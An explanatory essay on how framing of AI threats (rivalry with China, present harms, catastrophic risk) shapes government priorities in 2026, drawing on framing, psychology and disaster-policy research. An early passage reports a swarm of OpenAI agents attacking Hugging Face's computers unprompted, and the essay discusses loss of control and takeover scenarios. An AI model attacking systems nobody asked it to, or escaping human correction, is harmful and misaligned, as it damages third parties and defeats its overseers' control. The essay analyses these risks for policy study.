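# How threat framing shapes government AI priorities: strategic rivalry, present harms and catastrophic risk

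## Governments, AI threats and what counts as a priority

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies and governments should slow how quickly AI systems gain new abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, two of his main competitors, publicly agreed. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump about a slowdown, he replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

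The two men were closer on China than this exchange suggests. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* pointed out that Amodei also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as they could and to stop selling advanced chips to China. But Amodei thought the speed of development had itself become a danger, while Trump thought people who gave such warnings were describing things that would not happen.

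Governments have limited attention, money and legislative time, so they have to rank threats. Where a threat ranks may depend partly on what people say is at risk, whom they blame, and how near and tangible they make it seem. Political scientists study these choices as framing. The ranking matters for AI because a policy that responds to one threat can make another worse.

### Three threats

Strategic loss is the danger that a rival state gains a military, economic or technological lead through AI. WVIA's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported a warning of this kind from Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China".

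Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as fraud, discrimination, harm to children or lost jobs. Some of it comes from data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Companies are putting them in small towns across the United States, and AP found Americans of both parties worried about farmland, water and rising electricity bills.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death or to the lasting loss of human control, either through misuse or through the system's own behavior. A terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help would be misuse. In the second case, called loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

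Warnings of catastrophe mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a system that could do most intellectual work about as well as a person, though people in the field dispute which systems would qualify. Superintelligence would exceed human intelligence.

The same incident can be classed as a present harm or a warning of catastrophe, depending on whether people look at the damage it did or the damage a stronger system could do. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei granted that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, which makes the attack a small present harm. He still took it as a warning of catastrophe, because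 he thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet.

### What a frame contains

Scholars of political communication still widely use the definition of framing in Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame a situation is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular reading. A full frame has four parts: a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Many frames lack one or two. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, the judgement condemned them for atheistic aggression, and the remedy was US support for the other side.

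The same four parts apply to AI. An example is a hypothetical frontier model that runs in a large new data centre, finds flaws in software and breaks into computer networks with little human help.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic loss | A rival state gets an equal or better model and turns it on the country's networks | The rival's developers, and delay at home | Falling behind endangers the whole nation | Build faster; keep advanced chips from the rival |
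| Present harms | Criminals use the model for theft and fraud; nearby households pay more for power | The company that released the model and built the data centre | The company profits and others bear the cost | Liability for damage; data centres pay for their own energy |
| Catastrophic risk | Many copies of the model attack targets that nobody chose, and people cannot stop them | Developers who build faster than they learn to control what they build | Going on at this speed is reckless | Outside inspection; a slower pace until safeguards catch up |

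All three descriptions could be true of the model at once, but their remedies can conflict. Faster development is meant to prevent strategic loss but adds to catastrophic risk, so a government that fully accepts both frames has no consistent policy on pace. Charging data centres for their electricity, which addresses a present harm, is easier to combine with either frame, though it might slow construction somewhat. Scholars use the term "securitisation" for framing that presents survival as at stake and exceptional measures as the remedy.

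People who fear the same threat can frame it differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He attributed the danger to how developers train, test and safeguard their systems, and proposed principles for legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders attributed it to a technology that many experts say nobody can control, and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

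It is well established that at least some kinds of framing can change opinion. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the cautious programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble. Only 22 percent did when told that 400 people would die under the same programme. This result applies only partly to AI, because Kahneman and Tversky described one outcome in two ways, whereas the three AI frames concern different outcomes. A closer parallel, also from Entman, is a survey on AIDS in which a majority supported patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Entman added that even then someone with firm convictions might ignore the emphasis,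 and that finding a frame in a text does not show that the text influenced anybody.

Omission matters as much as emphasis. Entman observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders and news reports offered two remedies: war soon, or sanctions with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside that debate and got little publicity, so few people supported it and leaders felt no pressure to consider it.

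The AI debate of September 2026 had a similar gap, as many participants assumed that regulation slows development. Emily Feng, a White House correspondent, questioned this assumption in Kelly and Feng's *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, saying that China has strict domestic controls on AI and its companies have almost caught up with American ones. The comparison is imperfect, because China's strictest rules concern what content the public may see, not how companies train their most advanced models. Still, it suggests that a country may not have to choose between winning and regulating.

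### Five signs of a priority

A government's priority is the aim it favours when its aims conflict. It shows in what officials say, what the government funds, how it assigns staff, what it makes legally binding, and which aims it gives up for others.

Speeches are the easiest of these to collect but the weakest evidence, because they commit the speaker to very little. In September 2026 Johnson called AI safety measures a "top priority for me and for the Congress", but AP noted that neither he nor the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, offered concrete steps. Later that month Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", a change of name that requires no funding and places no limits on companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced it as the inauguration of "The Era of Super Intelligence".

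A government's statements can also understate its policy. Trump wrote in a September post that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Yet by December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), his administration's approach amounted to pre-release approval of advanced models.

Even in a large sample, how often politicians use a frame is a poor guide to its strength. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted on Twitter from 2017 through 2019. Of these, 417 used an innovation frame (growth and productivity), 413 an ethics frame (bias, rights, safety) and 187 a competition frame (losing to China). Schiff describes a remarkable consensus between the parties on the competition frame, even though it appeared less than half as often as the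 ethics frame.

A count of the phrase "arms race" would mix reporters, advocates and opponents, because writers use it for different purposes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 for references to AI competition and sorted the references by purpose: to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change, or to criticise the idea of a race. Explanation was the most common purpose.

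Spending is better evidence, because a government that spends money on one aim has less for others. But companies do most of the building in AI, and Feng put investment in data centres at about $1 trillion for the fiscal year. Much of the government's help comes as tax benefits and permits, which a list of spending programmes can miss. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would require data centres to meet efficiency standards to receive tax benefits. Whether such a condition passes would be better evidence of how much priority present harms receive than a small grant for research on them.

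In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House treats AI as a security matter, but it doesn't show which danger he is meant to work on. The Force then set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, a first move that suggests it may not be concerned only with beating China.

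A priority becomes an obligation only when it is made law. The accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with Trump in September is voluntary. Three bills in Congress would go much further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None had passed by early December, and Hashim and colleagues point out that most measures in the strictest bill would take effect only after 18 months. Measures against AI's local harms had got further in some places, with voters passing over 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in the November elections. These measures are binding, but they reflect voters' priorities more than a government's.

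A government's priorities are clearest when its aims conflict and it has to compromise on some of them. Chip sales are the best American example. A government that put the race with China above everything would presumably deny China the chips AI depends on. Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips, but he reversed some earlier limits and has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200. His administration has also refrained from sanctioning Chinese companies found to have copied American models on a large scale. NDTV attributes this restraint partly to Beijing's ability to withhold rare earths, minerals used in missiles and drones. The administration has therefore compromised to some extent on holding China back in order to pursue other aims. The extent is hard to judge because Beijing has itself avoided the H200 to build up its own chip industry.

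### How a frame and a policy can be linked

If officials speak of a race with China and their government then declines to restrain its AI companies, the talk may have caused the policy. The talk may instead justify a policy that the government chose for other reasons, or some event may have caused both.

If the frame caused the policy, it should have spread among officials before they decided. Officials who knew the same facts but used another frame should also have chosen differently, and those who held the frame should have acted on it even when doing so went against their own interests. Experiments that assign frames at random give the clearest test, although the participants are rarely policymakers.

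Outside the laboratory, researchers look at timing. Schiff compared the congressional messages with about 4.9 million public ones, using statistical models that test whether past changes in one series help predict later changes in the other. Public attention to AI predicted attention in Congress only when people discussed AI in general or its economic side, not when they discussed ethics. Schiff warns that the method can only suggest causation. The outcome measured is also messages from Congress, not budgets or laws.

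If a frame only justifies a policy, the evidence should look different. The policy would predate the frame or stay in place while the reasons for it changed, and officials would drop the frame wherever it implied something inconvenient. Washington has other possible motives for light regulation. Feng mentions the technology executives who advise Trump and his concern for an economy supported by AI investment. Chip sales to China fit the view that the frame is only a justification, since they please the industry and are hard to reconcile with a race, but they do not prove it. A president who sincerely feared China might still sell it some chips to protect his supply of rare earths, and only records of the deliberations could show which motive weighed more.

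Companies' warnings attract the same suspicion. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser, said that Amodei's call for a slowdown suggested "regulatory capture". He meant an attempt to secure an early lead through rules that hold back newer rivals. The same tests apply to a company. Amodei's sincerity would be more credible if Anthropic accepted burdens that its competitors did not, and he did commit the company to admitting outside evaluators whatever the others decided.

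If an event drives both the frame and the policy, both should rise soon afterwards, and officials who had never used the frame should change their position too. The Nvidia affair of autumn 2026 comes close to this pattern. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped to get restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that within weeks members of both parties were pushing for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. Amodei, for one, had already asked for tighter controls in September, and the scandal was what had changed by November.

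Even so, members of Congress drew different conclusions from the scandal. Many saw a need to keep chips from China. Senator Elizabeth Warren concluded more broadly that technology executives cannot police themselves and that Congress must regulate their businesses, AP reported in December. An event can make new policy possible, while the frames already in use influence which policy people favor. Separating the two influences would require comparing governments that faced the same event with different frames already in use.

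## What makes one threat feel nearer than another

Politicians often describe losing to China as an immediate threat and losing control of AI as a long-term one. People use "immediate" for several properties that need not occur together. A threat may be close in time, likely, or easy to picture. It may come from an adversary whom people can name. People may be able to watch it grow, for example through a ranking that changes every few months. A government may also already have a way to deal with it, such as a law or an agency, which makes the threat feel like something to act on today.

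The table gives a rough judgement of how three AI threats rated on each property in late 2026. "High" means the property makes the threat feel immediate.

| Property | Strategic loss | Present harms | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short time to onset | Medium: Chinese companies have almost caught up, but no state has yet used a lead in AI to dominate others | High: the harm is happening now | Disputed: forecasts for very capable AI run from a few years to several decades |
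| High likelihood | Disputed: losing first place for some months is plausible, lasting domination by a rival much less certain | High: victims and losses are on record | Disputed: published estimates run from a fraction of 1 percent to near certainty |
| Vividness | Medium: past wars and arms races supply images, though not of AI | High: news reports name victims | Low: most of the images come from films |
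| Identifiable adversary | High: a named state with named companies | Medium: people can blame a company or a fraudster, but often nobody in particular for a lost job | Low: the system comes from a domestic company, and perhaps nobody intends the harm |
| Visible progress | High: new models invite a fresh comparison of the two countries | Medium: power bills and court cases, in scattered places | Medium: a system's abilities are easier to track than people's ability to control it |
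| Ready instrument | High: export controls, permits, tax benefits | Medium: liability law, consumer protection, local ballot measures | Low: a voluntary accord, and bills that had not passed by early December |

A government that ranked threats by time and likelihood alone would put present harms first. Strategic loss has a clearer adversary, more visible progress and readier policy instruments, so officials who call it immediate are probably responding to how tangible it is. The row on instruments needs some caution, because a ready instrument is a result of priority as well as a cause. Washington has export controls because earlier governments took strategic threats seriously.

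### Strategic loss is also a forecast

A Chinese company may release a good model and take customers from an American one. Politicians warn of a larger danger, that a rival will use its lead in AI to gain military or economic power over everyone else. For that to happen, three predictions have to come true: AI becomes considerably more powerful, one state gets ahead and stays there long enough to matter, and its government turns the lead into power.

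In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) wrote that nobody can prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, so policymakers have to rely on assumptions and inferences, much as they do when they predict whether China will invade Taiwan. He meant this as a reason for caution about superintelligence, and he thought leaders were far less equipped to judge claims about AI than claims about Taiwan. Some of his technical doubts are out of date, since he wrote before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own. But his comparison also suggests that uncertainty about a danger is not usually enough reason to ignore it, since governments prepare for a war over Taiwan without knowing whether it will come.

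Forecasts of strategic loss and of loss of control also share the premise that AI will become very powerful. Someone who believes, as Trump does, that whoever wins AI wins, and who dismisses warnings about control, needs to explain why a system powerful enough to decide a contest between states would be easy to control. One possible explanation is that a model might be superb at finding flaws in software without ever acting against its operators' wishes. But that is an argument about how AI systems behave, and it gives no reason to think that one danger will arrive decades before the other.

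### How far away is very capable AI?

Forecasts made in 2026 put advanced AI anywhere from a few years to more than two decades away. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June by the Forecasting Research Institute, reported median forecasts for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), assuming AGI arrives before 2100. In late July, the estimate for the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus was October 2032, from about 1,900 participants. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026).

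Some of this gap comes from definitions. The institute defined AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Clark was talking only about building AI. Clark also works for a company that may benefit when people expect rapid progress.

The academic literature is no more settled. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, gathered in September 2024. Several of the papers cited a survey in which experts on average gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2061. One author argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Two others thought systems built on language models could reduce the likelihood of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues are suspicious of such figures because a number makes a guess look like a measurement and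 gives authority to whoever uses it.

"Long-horizon" is therefore a disputed label for loss of control, because it presents one side's forecast as a feature of the danger. It also leaves out how long a government needs to respond. The strictest bill before Congress has an 18-month delay, so a danger in 2028 was already close for legislators who had not acted by the end of 2026. Loss of control also does not depend on AGI, since people could lose control of a narrower system sooner or keep control of a general one.

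In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) objected to the division between near-term and long-term risks, arguing that people in the two camps neglect how their problems are connected. Research that makes current systems more transparent and reliable may help with more powerful ones, and the institutions that governments set up now will influence how they handle AI later.

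In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four questions that people tend to mix together: whether a worry is about current systems or much more advanced ones, whether the effects come soon or far in the future, whether they are well understood or speculative, and whether the worry covers effects of every size or only extreme ones. The answers can come in any combination. In his reading of the Hugging Face attack, for example, Amodei went from minor damage by current systems to an extreme harm within a year, and neither "near-term" nor "long-term" describes that worry well.

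In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk grows out of smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure networks and economic disruption. These harms weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. If she is right, an official who works on fraud or disinformation may already be working on catastrophic risk. However, it is hard to tell which harms accumulate, because societies absorb many of them.

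Even if the causes overlap, governments must still choose what to focus on. O'Shaughnessy cites the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. These applied only to models more powerful than any that existed at the time, so in his view they largely excused companies from responsibility for the products they were then bringing to market.

### Two threats with the same date

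A thought experiment can separate the effect of an enemy from the effect of time. A government learns of two threats to its electricity grid, each of which has a 10 percent chance of occurring in exactly five years and would kill 10,000 people. The first is that a hostile state's hackers shut down the grid, and the second is that the software agents running the grid shut it down because of an unintended fault. A government that cared only about date, likelihood and damage would give both threats the same priority.

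Most people would probably expect the hostile state to get more attention than the software fault, and there are sensible reasons for some of the difference. An enemy adapts, so if the government protects one power station, the hackers can choose another, and if they succeed they may try again. The government can also deter an enemy by threatening to retaliate, which would not prevent a software fault. But engineers who find a fault can often fix it for good, so the same money might save more lives if spent on faults.

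Suppose that neither event would happen twice and that an extra dollar reduces both dangers equally. If officials still prefer to defend against the hostile state, the reason must be that this threat involves an enemy. People can be angry at an enemy, and voters may reward a leader who stands up to one. A fault in the grid's software leads people to ask who bought the software, which is a less welcome question for officials.

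Researchers could measure this preference by moving the attack further into the future until officials ranked the two threats equally. If that happened when the attack had moved from five years away to eight, the presence of an enemy would have offset three years of delay.

In practice, the comparison is harder to make because the threat from China combines an enemy, regular news of progress and a use for export controls. Loss of control can also be presented as a threat from an enemy. Bareis and colleagues found that authors often define AI through its competition with humans, whether at chess or on the test Humanity's Last Exam, and present it as a rival that could overtake them. This gives the AI system roughly the role that China has in the race frame. It may make the danger easier to imagine, but it can also make it sound fictional.

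### Distance and abstraction

The best-known psychological account of distance is construal level theory. A construal is the mental picture someone forms of an event. In *Temporal Construal* (2003), Trope and Liberman proposed that people picture distant events more abstractly than near ones, keeping the few features that seem essential and dropping the details. On their account, this habit forms because details about a distant event usually become available only later, and it persists even when someone already has them. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) covers four kinds of psychological distance: time, space, social relation and likelihood.

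People judge an event by how they picture it, so its abstract features should count for more when it is distant, and its details should count for more when it is near. One of Trope and Liberman's examples is giving a dollar to a homeless person in the New York subway late at night. In the abstract this is "helping another person", which sounds better than the scene itself, so the act should seem more attractive from a year away. Distance can also make an act seem worse. "Cheating" sounds worse than glancing at a neighbour's exam paper, so the act should seem more objectionable when it is far in the future.

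If the theory is correct, the danger of an AI catastrophe could weigh more heavily while it is remote. In the abstract, human extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be. The details of one possible route to it might be quite ordinary, such as a company shortening a safety test to meet a deadline. This reasoning does not support the common idea that people neglect an AI catastrophe because it is distant and abstract.

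Neglect fits better with time discounting, the tendency to give later outcomes less weight. Trope and Liberman report that the weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, along a hyperbolic curve. A common formula for the discounted value is V = A / (1 + kD), where A is the outcome's value if it happened today, D is the delay and k is the person's impatience. With k at 0.25 per year, a loss of 100 counts as 80 if it is one year away, 29 at ten years and 27 at eleven. A new forecast that moved a catastrophe from eleven years away to ten would therefore raise concern only slightly, far less than one that moved it from next year to today.

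But discount rates vary widely. In the research that Trope and Liberman cite, people discounted losses less steeply than gains, and large rewards less steeply than small ones. A rate estimated from modest sums of money may therefore overstate how much people discount an enormous loss.

Construal level theory itself has done badly in recent tests. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla et al., 2025) reports four experiments at 78 laboratories with 11,775 people. Participants imagined everyday actions as either near or distant and chose whether to describe each one by its purpose or by how it is done. For "growing a garden", a standard item on the questionnaire, the options are "getting fresh vegetables" and "planting seeds".

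An earlier study of distance in time had found a large difference between the two groups, 0.92 standard deviations, but Calderon and colleagues found a difference of 0.08. For distance in space the effect fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and for likelihood it was 0.03. For social distance it was -0.27, the opposite of the predicted direction. This reversal probably occurred because descriptions of purpose also sounded more positive, and it vanished once Calderon and colleagues allowed for that. In SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a psychology conference, a team repeated 20 randomly selected studies with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

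Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive, that some translations changed the meaning of the material, and that the instructions about distance were weak or confusing. They also ran a new study, which found an effect of distance in time. Inattention probably explains little, because the estimates hardly changed when Calderon and colleagues excluded the 17 percent of participants who had failed a comprehension check. The other objections are harder to rule out, but even if the effect exists, it is probably too small to explain why a government would rank one threat above another.

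Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance makes people think abstractly. Distance could still affect what people do in some other way, and research on climate change comes closer to answering that question. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the evidence and found little support for campaigners' long-held assumption that people do too little about climate change because it seems far away. Most people in opinion polls already thought that climate change was happening now and close by. Those who saw it as distant did not necessarily do less about it, and attempts to make it feel closer did not reliably lead to more action.

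*Climate Change From a Distance* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019) found similarly mixed results in Australia. In the first of two surveys, each of just over 200 people, those who felt closer to climate change were more willing to make personal sacrifices. The second survey did not find this link. A third study, an experiment with 319 people, varied how distant climate change seemed. Making it seem nearer did not increase donations or other environmental behaviour, and people did somewhat more when it seemed further off in time. None of the three studies found that people who saw climate change as distant thought more abstractly.

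Nearness may instead change how people decide what to support. In the two experiments in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, people who thought of climate change as distant relied more on their scepticism, and people who thought of it as near relied more on fear. If the same holds for AI, a warning about next year might win no more support than a warning about 2045, but support would depend more on how frightened people are.

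These results may not fully apply to government AI priorities. The climate studies measured the public's attitudes and donations, while budgets depend on officials. Most people also regard climate change as already present, so campaigners can do little to make it feel nearer, though they may be able to do more with AI.

### What comes to mind

The availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973, is a more promising explanation for the appeal of tangible threats. People judge how likely or common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common events are easy to remember, but it fails when something else, such as heavy news coverage, makes an example memorable.

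Tversky and Kahneman showed this by asking people whether letters such as K and R appear more often at the beginning of English words or in third place. Most people chose the beginning, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter, but every letter in the test is more common in third place.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of availability to AI. Its example was Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. People who know his story may think such deaths are more common than they are. According to the paper, public warnings about extinction had produced almost no online searches for "AI regulation", but searches rose in late August 2025, when suicides linked to AI were in the news. The timing is weak evidence that the news caused the rise, and the paper comes from campaigners and policy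 analysts who want to mobilise the public. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if availability mattered.

Loss of control has no comparable case. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people avoid reminders of death and underestimate exponential growth, though avoidance of death cannot be the whole explanation, since warnings of war also bring death to mind. As a counterexample, they consider the film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion in 1983 even though nobody had lived through a full nuclear war. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

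People can draw on the same memories to imagine strategic loss. Even those who have no idea what a Chinese lead in AI would look like can picture a war or an arms race. For loss of control, the closest thing most people have is *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, which they know are fiction.

How likely a threat seems depends partly on how easily people can recall examples of it (its availability), and is separate from how soon they expect it. A single incident could therefore make loss of control seem more serious even if no forecaster changed the date they expect it. The Hugging Face attack was a real incident of this kind, but it left no victims for people to remember.

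### When abstraction helps

So far, tangible threats seem to have the advantage. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) gives a reason to expect the opposite when leaders want people to accept exceptional measures. He distinguishes "low" AGI, commercial systems that the public can use, from "high" AGI, systems that states develop for defence, intelligence and their own survival.

Many people work with commercial AI systems every day. If officials call these systems a threat to civilisation and propose to ban their development, they contradict engineers and users who have seen gradual improvements and faults that seem manageable. Hardly anyone has direct experience of a rival state's secret military AI. People have to infer what it can do and what the rival intends, so an alarming account of it meets little resistance. Securitisation should therefore be easier for a rival's AI than for a domestic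 company's model. Max also points out that governments can create this distance themselves by classifying a programme, which leaves fewer people able to dispute what officials claim about it.

Max offers no data for this, and he relies on construal level theory, although the replications have cast doubt on its central claim. But his argument doesn't need the theory, only the plausible premise that people resist claims that contradict their own experience. That premise also suggests that direct experience could weaken resistance to warnings about commercial AI. For example, an engineer whose company's network has been attacked by a swarm of agents has experience that supports alarm.

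Vividness and Max's argument imply different effects of more information. Suppose an intelligence agency published a detailed account of a Chinese military model, including its faults. If vividness matters most, support for exceptional measures should rise. If Max is right that officials benefit mainly from the public's lack of experience, support should fall, because people could now check the claims. The Megaspeed affair fits vividness better, since pressure for export controls grew after a story about one suspected spy, but that story gave the public no new experience of Chinese AI.

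## Why governments spend little on rare catastrophes

An official can understand a catastrophic risk and still do little about it. Suppose a budget minister believes the forecasts and can picture the disaster as clearly as last year's flood. She still has to decide whether to spend money now on preventing something that probably won't happen while she is in office. If it doesn't happen, nobody can tell whether her spending made the difference, and her opponents can call it waste.

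### What voters reward

Some of the best evidence on this incentive comes from floods, storms and fires in the United States. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county results for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in the three years before each vote. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning.

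Counties that often flood may differ politically from those that don't, so Healy and Malhotra looked at how each county's vote changed as disaster spending there changed. They controlled for national trends, disaster damage and each county's previous vote. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. They estimated that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

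Yet each extra dollar spent on preparedness reduced damage by about $7.37 within a single four-year election cycle. Flood defences keep protecting people after that, but each cycle's saving is worth about two-thirds of the one before, assuming the defences depreciate by 6 percent a year and the money could have earned 4 percent interest elsewhere. The total comes to about $15. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports a similar figure of $13 from the US Chamber of Commerce. These are averages, and the next dollar would probably save less, because governments tend to start with the most urgent projects. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

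Voter impatience does not explain low spending on preparedness well. If voters had short memories, spending in the year before an election should have won more votes than earlier spending, but it did not. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, even though the president could easily have claimed credit for them.

Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief for collective purposes such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness is collective. A levee protects everyone behind it, including people who don't know it is there, but none of them receives money. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness spending if they received it directly.

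### Do voters oppose prevention, or just not notice it?

Healy and Malhotra concluded from voting data that voters "seem interested only in the cure", but voters can't reward anyone for building a levee they don't know about. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked people directly for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention first and 20 percent preferred relief. Prevention had majority support even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government, and the preference was still strong when the researchers repeated the questions in 2023.

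Survey respondents also judged hypothetical governors running for re-election, and were told that any extra spending had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. More spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as more spending on relief. The few real ballots on preparedness point the same way. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82 percent of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness, compared with 75 percent of state referendums on all subjects. Some of the 11 took place soon after a disaster, when support may have been unusually high.

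The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Respondents were shown the hypothetical governors' spending directly, whereas real prevention rarely makes the news. Politicians may also misjudge the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise preparedness, so voters continue to hear little about it.

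It is less clear that voters would support paying to prevent an AI catastrophe. In the experiment reported in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), people gave delayed benefits less weight, in large part because they were uncertain how policies would work out in the long run. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, argue that support for public investment depends on whether people trust institutions to deliver the promised benefit. Most people have some idea of what a levee does, and engineers can say roughly how high a flood it will hold back, but nobody can yet give a similar guarantee for a rule meant to prevent loss of control over AI. Even someone who strongly favours prevention might reasonably doubt that such a rule would work.

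### A short term in office is not enough

Election cycles alone can't fully explain why governments neglect rare catastrophes, as an invented example shows. Suppose threat A has a 40 percent chance of causing 1 unit of damage to a country during a government's four-year term, while threat B has a 2 percent chance each year of causing 100 units of damage worldwide.

The chance that B happens at least once in a four-year term is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 percent, so its expected cost over the term is about 7.8 units, compared with 0.4 for A. Even a government that ignored everything after the next election should worry almost twenty times as much about B as about A.

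The ranking changes when the government counts less of the damage. Suppose that 5 percent of B's damage would fall on the government's own country and that it ignores the rest. B's expected damage then falls to about 0.39, level with A's. Now suppose officials care only about their careers, and that they would lose their jobs, which they value at 1 unit, in either disaster. B's hundredfold greater damage would not add to their loss, so B now counts for about a fifth as much as A.

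| What officials count | Expected cost of A over the term | Expected cost of B over the term |
|---|---|---|
| All damage, worldwide | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Damage in their own country | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Loss of their own jobs | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The example depends heavily on B's probability. At 0.1 percent a year, the expected loss from B over the term would be only about 0.4 units for the whole world, so a government that cared equally about everyone on Earth would rank the two threats equally. Published estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than the gap between 0.1 and 2 percent. Some officials who appear to neglect the danger may believe the lower estimates.

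Elections matter more when a remedy is slow. If a defence against a rare catastrophe takes six years to build, the current government pays for it but the protection arrives under a later one. The same problem arises when a danger is small today but growing, because most of the expected damage falls after the current government's term ends.

*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) gives a broader account of why societies mismanage rare catastrophes. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource, such as a pasture or a fishery, each have a reason to overuse it. Societies can overcome that tragedy by learning from experience, according to CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture Wiener gave for a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. Fishermen, for example, see their catches shrink and agree on quotas. Societies can't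 learn this way from a catastrophe that happens once in many generations, and they may not survive the first one.

Wiener argues that rare catastrophes are neglected mainly because people have no examples to recall, their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, and penalties are too weak to deter whoever creates the danger. The third reason resembles the last row of the table. Bankruptcy limits what a company can pay, so a company that might cause a trillion dollars of damage can lose little more in court than one that might cause damage equal to everything it owns.

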